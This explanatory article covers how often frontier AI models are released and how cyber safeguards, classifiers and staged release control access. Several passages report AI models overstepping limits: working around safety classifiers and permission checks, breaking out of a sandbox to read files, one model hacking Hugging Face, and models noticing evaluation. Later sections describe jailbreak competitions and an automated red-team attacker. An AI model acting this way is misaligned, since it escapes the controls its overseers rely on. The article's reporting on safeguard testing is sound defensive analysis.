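# How often frontier AI models are released, and how cybersecurity safeguards decide who can use them

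## What a model release is, and why cybersecurity complicates it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence at the time. Only a few companies build such models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, which can range from giving a few invited testers access to publishing the model as a file that anyone can download.

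Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company declined to sell the model to the general public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access for defensive work to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Knowing what the product consists of helps explain why a company would finish it and then withhold it from most customers.

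### How a model is made

A model is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

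Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It needs less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Staff may train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from human raters or, where possible, from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specification. They can also fine-tune a finished model later without repeating pretraining.

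Automatic checks suit computer code very well. As a side effect, a model that gets better at writing and repairing software for paying customers is likely to get better at breaking it too, whatever the company intends. Anthropic, for example, attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning.

A model can also learn through distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" to imitate its answers.

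During training, developers save snapshots, which are copies of the model's weights at various points. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products released that September, the company tests several snapshots, then bases its judgement of risk on the release candidate (the copy it means to ship) and the trend leading up to it. For some tests of dangerous knowledge, it used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards, because a model that refuses questions about pathogens scores badly even if it could answer them. Anthropic therefore ran some tests on a different copy from the one customers got. It describes the earlier snapshot as representative, but notes that it still sometimes refused or underperformed.

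### One set of weights, several products

To turn a model's weights into a product, a company has to add other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Such systems often include a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that determines whether to block a request or an answer. Because the classifier is outside the weights, a company can switch it on for one customer and off for another customer of the same model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos products, for example, are the same model in two configurations.

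The alternative would be to train two models, one that can attack software and one that can't. The company would pay for much of the training and testing twice. The second model would probably also be worse at programming, because a model that can't recognise a security hole can't be relied on to close it.

The software around a model can also change much faster than the model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, it added a note that it had changed the Fable 5 safeguard meant to keep people from using the model to develop rival frontier models. From then on, requests that triggered this safeguard went to an older Claude model, although the product was still called Fable 5.

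Published scores don't always show the performance that users get. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a version released in November 2026, gives most benchmark scores for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, but gives the cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2. The 76.3% on a test called CyScenarioBench therefore describes what the weights can do. An ordinary subscriber to Fable 5.2 will not get that performance because the system routes many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

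### The steps of release, and what a company can undo

Companies usually widen access to a model in steps, a practice known as staged release. The table lists five steps and what a company can still take back at each.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the company can take back | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | Everything, unless somebody steals the weights | Actions the model has already taken on the company's systems |
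| Outside testing | Invited evaluators | Access; it can also retrain the model before launch | What the testers have learned |
| Restricted release | Users and organisations it has vetted | Access, one customer at a time | Vulnerabilities and exploits that users already have |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms | Access for everyone at once | Answers already given, including any that a rival has saved for distillation |
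| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Its own download page | Every copy that somebody has made |

Even when a model is used only inside the company that developed it, it does real work on real systems, and outsiders learn very little about it. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1, the company's monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Outside testing also carries some risk. One partner saw the same model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

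Up to and including general availability, the weights stay on servers that the company or its cloud partners run. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center article on terrorist misuse of AI, defines a closed model as one that users can reach only through the developer's interface, and that the developer can update, restrict, and withdraw while seeing who uses it for what. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their June 2026 launch and later restored it. But a suspension only prevents future use, and any working attack code a user has already obtained will still work after the account is closed.

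In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. People who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody can make them run a classifier alongside it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers but not much of one for determined ones. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to publish weights should set their warning thresholds at a lower level of capability, because no later safeguard will reduce the risk.

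Tse and colleagues also give reasons for openness, some of which apply directly to cybersecurity. Defenders can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines without needing permission from a few companies. The largest open models also take so much hardware and expertise to run and modify that they see well-resourced actors as the main misuse risk. This is only partly reassuring, because states and organised criminals are among the attackers that defenders worry about most.

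Stealing a model's weights bypasses all the steps of a release. Stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, possibly without any of the precautions a developer takes before publishing. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### One flaw and the two people who want to know about it

Mythos Preview found many bugs, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure and is known for being very hard to attack. The bug let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

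The mistake in the code is a vulnerability, and a program that makes the fatal connection is an exploit. Until the maintainers of OpenBSD learned of the mistake, it was also a zero-day, meaning they had had zero days to fix it. People also use the word for an attack on such a flaw. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. Anthropic reported the mistake, and the maintainers issued a patch, a corrected piece of code. The flaw was then no longer a zero-day, but anyone who had not installed the patch was still vulnerable.

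Suppose a bank protects its network with OpenBSD firewalls and hires a security firm to try to crash them. This is a penetration test, an attack with the owner's permission. The tester needs the exploit as much as a criminal would.

A crash is a fairly mild result. Mythos Preview linked several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that somebody with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, so human reviewers had plenty of time to spot them.

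Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it is useful both for defending computer systems and for attacking them. For example, a maintainer or an attacker could have found the OpenBSD flaw by giving a model the public networking code and asking whether a stranger could use it to crash the machine. The same correct answer would help the maintainer write a patch or the attacker write an exploit. In an account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic observes that only context distinguishes legitimate penetration testing and similar work from harmful uses, specifically who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A model that has only the text of a request can do little to check either. Refusing everyone is no solution, because the flaw would remain until somebody found it by other means.

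Attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a vulnerability from its patch or from a public report about it. For many of the flaws still unpatched in April, Anthropic therefore published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

Security researchers have long accepted this leakage because they believe, as does the US government, that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The argument has a good record, but it developed when only a small number of experts could find serious flaws, and they worked slowly. It also depends on maintainers being able to fix flaws about as fast as they are reported. Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one that remains unfixed. It is not clear that disclosure still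 helps defenders more at that speed, and no general principle about disclosure will settle the question.

The danger of an answer also depends on when somebody gets it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find it at that time, so a model that could would have helped an attacker a great deal. An attacker who gets the same answer from a model today gains nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. So a company has to keep reassessing which answers to forbid, because what attackers can already get elsewhere changes whenever anybody releases a stronger model.

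### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for managing risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the practice into law. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and commits the company to testing its models against them. A system card covers a particular release. The developer publishes it alongside the model to report on capabilities, safeguards and the reasons for the decision to deploy. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic, which sells the models, wrote the card and states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, with outside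 evaluators adding their own. A system card is therefore a detailed account from an interested party, and there is often no comparably detailed source to check it against.

Why do companies release new models so quickly when each stronger one changes what an attacker can do? And what requirements must a model meet before everyone may use it?

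## How often new models appear, and why companies release small upgrades

Between 5 August 2025 and 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched a new or upgraded Claude model seventeen times, or about once every 29 days. Each Fable and Mythos pair counts as one launch because the two models share the same weights.

Claude models come in tiers. Haiku is the cheapest, Sonnet is in the middle, and Opus was at the top until Anthropic added the Mythos class, which also includes Fable. OpenAI's latest names work similarly, with Astra as its most capable model and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. The dates for Claude come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Model deprecations*, which lists when each model will be retired.

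| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, xAI and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5th) | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 (29th) | – | – |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 (15th) | – | – |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24th) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 |
| December 2025 | – | GPT-5.2 (11th) | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5th) | – |
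| April 2026 | Mythos Preview (7th, restricted), Opus 4.7 (16th) | – | – |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 (28th) | – | – |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | – | – |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 (24th) | GPT-5.6 | – |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd) | – |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 (7th) | – | – |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) | Gemini 4 Carbon (by the 9th), Grok 4.7 (by the 17th) |

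In the first half of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later, and then GPT-5.5 and a restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to 9to5Mac. In the autumn it added GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.1 Sol. Elon Musk's xAI had just released Grok 4.7 when GPT-6.2 appeared, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*.

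### Working out the interval

How long customers wait for a new model depends on which releases count as new models. In the line that runs from the Opus models of spring 2026 to the Fable models, Opus 4.8 (28 May) came 42 days after Opus 4.7 (16 April). Fable 5 (9 June) followed 12 days later, Fable 5.1 (1 September) 84 days after that, and Fable 5.2 (9 November) after another 69. The four gaps total 207 days, an average of 52. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1, and nobody could use it during that time.

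That line leaves out five other Claude models that Anthropic launched in the same 207 days.

| What counts, from 16 April to 9 November 2026 | Launches | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every Claude model | 10 | 23 days |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the three Fable versions | 5 | 52 days |
| The Opus family only | 4 | 53 days |
| The Fable family only | 3 | 77 days |
| New model classes open to everyone | 1 | No gap to measure |

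New model classes are much rarer than upgrades. The identifiers of the first Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models are dated February and March 2024, and Anthropic did not add another class until Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 25 months later. Anyone who proposes a compulsory waiting period between releases therefore has to define a release, because the current gap is three weeks if upgrades count and two years if only new classes do.

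Anthropic has been releasing models more often. It launched one every 46 days on average up to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and one every 23 days after that. Some of the increase comes from having one more model family to upgrade, but the gaps between Opus releases also shrank, from 111, 73 and 70 days to 42, 57 and 60 days.

OpenAI deliberately cut back its frontier development in August 2026 after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* noted that GPT-6 Astra still arrived a little under two months after GPT-5.6, and said it might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside analyst's note, nevertheless described OpenAI as having fallen behind the pace of its rivals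 and of open-weight developers, so even two months between models is slow by this industry's standards.

### How a company can build an upgrade in weeks

Pretraining takes weeks or months, but a company can repeat post-training on a model it already has, so frequent upgrades probably consist mostly of new post-training.

OpenAI released a fairly clear example of a small upgrade in November 2026. It announced GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th, and on the 23rd it began giving ChatGPT subscribers a version of Sol tuned for ordinary conversation. It did not pretrain another model in those six days. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, this version scored 71.7% on image understanding, up from 47.4% for the earlier GPT-6, and 78.1% on following complicated instructions, up from 62.5%. Some of the gain was presumably already in Sol, so the scores don't isolate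 the effect of the tuning.

An earlier release, GPT-5.3-Codex, seems to recombine existing skills. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as combining the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released it 56 days after GPT-5.2.

Some small upgrades may involve more than post-training. Opus 4.7, for example, came with a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the short chunks, called tokens, that a model reads and writes. A network learns what its tokens mean mainly during pretraining, so a changed tokenizer suggests that Anthropic redid at least part of that stage. This is an inference, since Anthropic presented the model simply as a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6. Companies seldom disclose how much each stage of training contributed to an improvement. The case for post-training as the main source rests largely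 on the short time between releases, which leaves little room for anything else.

AI also does a growing share of the work. Moise (2026), in *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that Anthropic says its engineers use Claude to write more than 90% of the code changes they merge. In one project, a team of AI agents rewrote a working service in another programming language, and the new version starts about 26 times faster.

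In the system card for Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, so the 90% figure does not mean that the company now develops models ten times as fast. Anthropic also describes the model as far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

The two statements are compatible, because writing code is only part of the work between releases. Suppose it takes 40% of the time and AI reduces that to nothing. If training runs and safety tests take as long as before, the whole cycle shrinks to 60% of its former length, a speed-up of 1.67 times. A 70-day gap, like the one before Opus 4.7, would become 42 days, like the one after it. The 40% is invented and the match with the real dates is a coincidence, but the example shows how a speed-up of less than two times could still explain much of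 the shortening in the gaps between releases.

AI is probably contributing more to the development of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first public OpenAI model to reach it, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that during training Anthropic limited the model's gains in skills such as designing better language models, keeping those skills at about the level of Opus 5.5.

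### Rivals and the ease of switching

Outside observers first point to competition to explain quick releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3. SunStar's *OpenAI releases new upgraded version of its GPT-5 model amid intensifying competition* (2025) cited observers who saw the rapid succession of models as a sign of mounting competitive pressure, and 9to5Mac calls GPT-5.2 a response to Gemini. Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025), however, reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, confirmed an internal alert about Google but denied that it had sped up the release.

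The denial is believable about building the model, because no company can build one in the few weeks after a rival's launch. But a company can choose when to release a finished model, and the release dates suggest that rivals' launches may influence that choice. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day. Fable 5.1 came out two days before GPT-6 Astra, which an investor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* called "quite a flex".

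These coincidences are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic launches models so often. About half of all days between August 2025 and November 2026 were within eight days of a Claude launch, so about half of OpenAI's launches would be expected to fall that close to one even if OpenAI had chosen its dates at random.

Prices are better evidence that the two companies respond to each other. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 9 November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. Goel pointed out in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that this was less than Astra's price. Eight days later OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Neither company has said that it was matching the other, but setting the same prices twice is unlikely to be a coincidence.

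Customers can easily leave one firm for the other. A developer's program selects a model by its name, such as "claude-fable-5-2", and the big cloud companies increasingly sell both firms' models. Axios interprets all the changes in Fable 5.1, including price cuts and looser safeguards, as an effort to keep customers. It quotes a founder whose users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them so often. Changing supplier involves rewriting and retesting prompts, but moving to the next Claude model can require the same work, so frequent upgrades weaken one of the main reasons to stay.

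### Falling prices

Many of these releases are more interesting for their price than for their ability.

| Model | Launch | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 / $25 |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 | April to July 2026 | $5 / $25 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $4 / $20 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | June and September 2026 | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 / $40 |
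| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 / $10 |

Opus 4.5 cost two-thirds less than the previous Opus, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5.

List prices can mislead in either direction, because customers pay by the token and models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Opus 4.7 kept the price of Opus 4.6, but its new tokenizer turns the same text into as many as 1.35 times the tokens, so text that cost $5 to process could now cost up to $6.75. Anthropic's own coding test was favourable overall, though the company advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic. With Opus 5.5, the token price fell by 20%, but the cost of typical work fell by about 40%. In *Anthropic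 releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Franzen (2026) attributes the larger drop to the model using fewer tokens. If so, it uses roughly a quarter fewer (0.6 divided by 0.8 is 0.75), or a slightly smaller reduction, because part of the saving came from caching (reusing text the model has already processed), whose price fell by more than 20%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a larger saving, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The 20% cut in the token price can explain only a small part of that saving.

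Companies regularly sell their best model at a high price and then undercut it with a cheaper one. Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price, 45 days after Fable 5 went on sale. Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work for 60% less per token, after only 21 days. GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test of everyday tasks at about one-seventh of the cost. The practice predates these models. When Sonnet 4.5 appeared in September 2025, Artificial Ignorance's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy* complained that Anthropic seemed to be cannibalising its own flagship within months.

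If a company doesn't offer a cheaper alternative to its own flagship, a rival can. Customers also want cheaper models. In May 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* reported that customers were increasingly looking for ways to spend less on AI, and that same week Anthropic promised to offer much of what Opus could do at a lower cost. Mediasat reported that Anthropic kept recommending Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks even after Fable 5.2 beat it on nearly every test.

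### Too few chips, and investors to satisfy

Anthropic has been open about not having enough computing capacity. When it launched Fable 5, it told subscribers they could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June and would then have to buy credits until capacity allowed otherwise. The suspension of 12 June overtook this plan. By November, Pro subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

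A model that does the same work with fewer tokens lets a company serve more customers from the same chips, so a chip shortage is a reason to release an efficient model as soon as it is ready. It is also a reason to retire old models, because each set of weights occupies hardware for as long as customers can call it. In late November 2026 Anthropic listed 16 active models, which came from 13 different sets of weights. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the capacity for new ones.

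There is much less evidence that investors influence release schedules. OpenAI was committing tens of billions of dollars to computing before it had made a profit, so it needed new products to sell. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was confident that revenue would grow enough to cover the cost. Some outsiders connect particular launches to share offerings. Axios mentioned that observers widely expected Anthropic to file for one in the month when it released Fable 5.1, and Moise also linked Fable 5.2 to a share offering. Anthropic has not given this as a reason. A share offering might affect the timing of one or two launches, but Anthropic had already been releasing models at a fast pace for a year.

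### The argument for small steps

Companies also defend frequent releases as the safer course. OpenAI, the best-known advocate, calls this iterative deployment. Developers can't foresee every use of a model, so some problems show up only after release. A small upgrade should bring small problems, which the company can correct before the next one. Schools, employers and governments also adapt to models they can try. A company that stops releasing models may keep improving them in private, and if it does so for two years, the public will get all the changes at once.

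Some evidence supports the point about correction. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards too strict at launch, and each later version has blocked fewer harmless requests. It also released Opus 4.7 partly to try out safeguards for stronger models, which gave it experience that no laboratory test could have supplied.

The part about society is harder to accept at the current speed. It supports small steps, but many small steps can add up to the same change in the same time as one large one. An employer who needs a year to reorganise a department gains little from receiving that year's progress in ten releases instead of one. In the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%.

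Mythos Preview also weakens the argument that small public releases prepare people for more capable models. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the preceding months, but these had not prepared anybody for a model whose hacking ability Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. A public version followed 63 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this happened for a model that no existing safeguard could make safe.

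Companies would also want to deploy iteratively for commercial reasons, so the practice alone doesn't show their motive. Cases where caution went against a company's commercial interests are more informative. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for extra safety tests after determining that the model might reach the company's highest cyber risk level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So companies sometimes put safety ahead of commercial interests, although in both cases the public had some version of the model within a few months.

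In September 2026 Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the advance of the most capable models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presented that model as the company's first release since the call. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 followed within 15 days, and Fable 5.2 after 48 days. One can defend the first three as cheaper ways to get abilities already on sale, but not Fable 5.2, which Anthropic advertised as its most capable model for technical work.

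### What the pace costs

Customers who build software on a model have to switch to another when its developer retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and after the retirement date every request to the old model fails. Make, a company whose customers automate office tasks, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation still using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working on that day. It suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6. By the end of September, Anthropic had released two newer Sonnets and was recommending the second instead.

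Developers who switch to a new model may have to change more than its name in their code. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, so prompts that used to work can produce unexpected results, and Anthropic told users to revise them. Developers used to adjust how random a model's answers were with a parameter called temperature, but Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a program sets it to anything but the default. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the parameter from the newest version of its interface.

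Customers don't have to take every upgrade. Anthropic normally promises to keep a publicly released model available for at least a year after launch, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. A customer who switches only when forced to will therefore switch about once a year. This doesn't help researchers who want to repeat an old experiment or compare models over time. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges this drawback for research. The company has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point.

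Version numbers are little help in judging which upgrades matter. Anthropic called Opus 4.8 a "modest but tangible improvement" on Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 was also a 0.1 step, but TechSpot reported that it scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a computer, up from 24.7% for Fable 5. The next 0.1 step raised the score to 74.6%. OpenAI's version numbers are no more informative. GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to make ChatGPT's tone less embarrassing, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity.

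Frequent releases are probably hardest on outside testers. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, and a firm called Frontier Design both tested Opus 5.5 before its launch on 22 September and the model behind Fable 5.2 before its launch on 9 November. They had at most seven weeks between the two launches to test the second model, and the developer needs some of that time to act on what they find. Anthropic described the initial testing window that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had for Fable 5 as brief. The models are also becoming harder to test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

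## How an interim release prepares the next model

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it planned to try new cyber safeguards on weaker models before selling any model of that class to the public. Nine days later it released Opus 4.7, the first of those weaker models.

Anthropic limited Opus 4.7's usefulness to attackers in two ways. During training, it experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills while leaving its other skills alone. At launch, it switched on safeguards that automatically block requests that appear to involve prohibited or high-risk cyber use. Anthropic expected real-world experience with these safeguards to help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models.

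When Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May, Anthropic wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview still needed stronger safeguards, but that it expected to offer such models to all customers within weeks. It then did so with Fable 5.

An interim model of this kind can be useful in four ways. The company can tune its classifiers on real traffic from the model's customers. Outsiders can attack the safeguards on the interim model instead of on the stronger one. The company can assess the interim model less thoroughly because it has already assessed a more capable one. Once the stronger model is on sale, the interim model can answer the requests that the stronger model's safeguards block.

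### Reducing a skill in training

Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its own frontier models. The timing was awkward. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported that users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of scaling it back to save money or computing power. Anthropic denied making any changes to free up computing power for other projects.

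It is hard to tell whether the reduction worked. In Anthropic's launch chart, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. The gap is about 11 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and the standard error of a score like this is about 1.1 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Similar scores could still mean the reduction worked, because Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, and cyber skill normally rises with coding skill. Only a comparison with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the same way without the reduction could show whether it worked, and the published scores compare Opus 4.7 only with other models.

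Opus 4.8 doesn't settle the question either. The cyber chapter of its system card doesn't mention reducing the model's cyber skills during training. Anthropic found that, with safeguards off, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests. For example, it turned browser flaws into complete exploits in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. The gain would fit Anthropic having suppressed the skill in Opus 4.7 and then stopped, but it would also fit an ordinary upgrade. In a different test, Opus 4.7 got further than Opus 4.8 on a few targets.

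Opus 5, released in July, gives stronger reason to doubt that training can keep a model's cyber skill low for long. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cyber tasks, yet it produced complete exploits in 52.4% of attempts on the same browser test. As with Mythos Preview, the skill probably came from general coding ability.

Reducing a model's cybersecurity skill also disadvantages defenders. A verified security professional can ask Anthropic to lift the blocks on Opus 4.7, but doing so doesn't restore an ability that training has removed.

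### Learning from real traffic

A cyber classifier has to pick out a few attackers among a very large number of programmers, many of whom routinely discuss crashes, passwords and exploits. A company can make up examples of both groups' requests, but it needs real customer traffic to measure how often the classifier would interrupt ordinary work. Opus 4.7 had been on sale for 54 days when Fable 5 launched, and Opus 4.8 for 12. If real traffic shaped the Fable 5 safeguards, most of it must have come from Opus 4.7.

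Anthropic has published little about what it learned from that traffic. The safeguards got stricter between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, with safeguards on, Opus 4.7 could still reproduce 7.1% of the flaws in CyberGym and Opus 4.8 only 1.0%, but the company doesn't attribute the improvement to experience with customers. The cyber chapters of the system cards for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 don't report how often the Opus 4.7 safeguards interrupted customers, how often they did so wrongly, or whether they stopped any attackers.

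For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the classifiers on a collection of harmful cyber exchanges. It altered these to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then added attacks that its automated systems had generated. It doesn't say how many of the original exchanges, if any, came from Opus customers. It acknowledges that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and left precision for later. So after eight weeks of real traffic, the classifiers still interfered with harmless work.

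The clearest documented use of the traffic came after Fable 5 was already on sale. While preparing Opus 5, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. It then measured how many of these sessions each model's safeguards would block, and Opus 5's blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's. Traffic from the interim models thus helped Anthropic loosen safeguards already in use, whereas in April the company had presented it as a way to make the first broad release possible.

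The method has some weaknesses. The result depends on which requests a language model classifies as defensive. Customers who were repeatedly blocked may have stopped asking, which would leave the sample with too few of the requests that matter most. People may also bring harder problems to a stronger model than they brought to Opus 4.7.

### Standing in for the stronger model

A company that wants thousands of outsiders to attack its new safeguards has to give them access to the protected model. With a Mythos-class model, that would give strangers access to dangerous abilities before anyone knew whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic instead put very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and opened that version to a public competition, so a successful attacker would get only the abilities of a model that was already on sale.

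The public competition drew about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, while a private one on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000. Neither produced a universal jailbreak. Several security firms that Anthropic hired also worked mostly on the Opus 4.8 stand-in.

Anthropic also used Opus 4.7 in these tests, as an automated attacker without the usual refusals. It could make up to 400 calls to the target model and rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. The company chose attack tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

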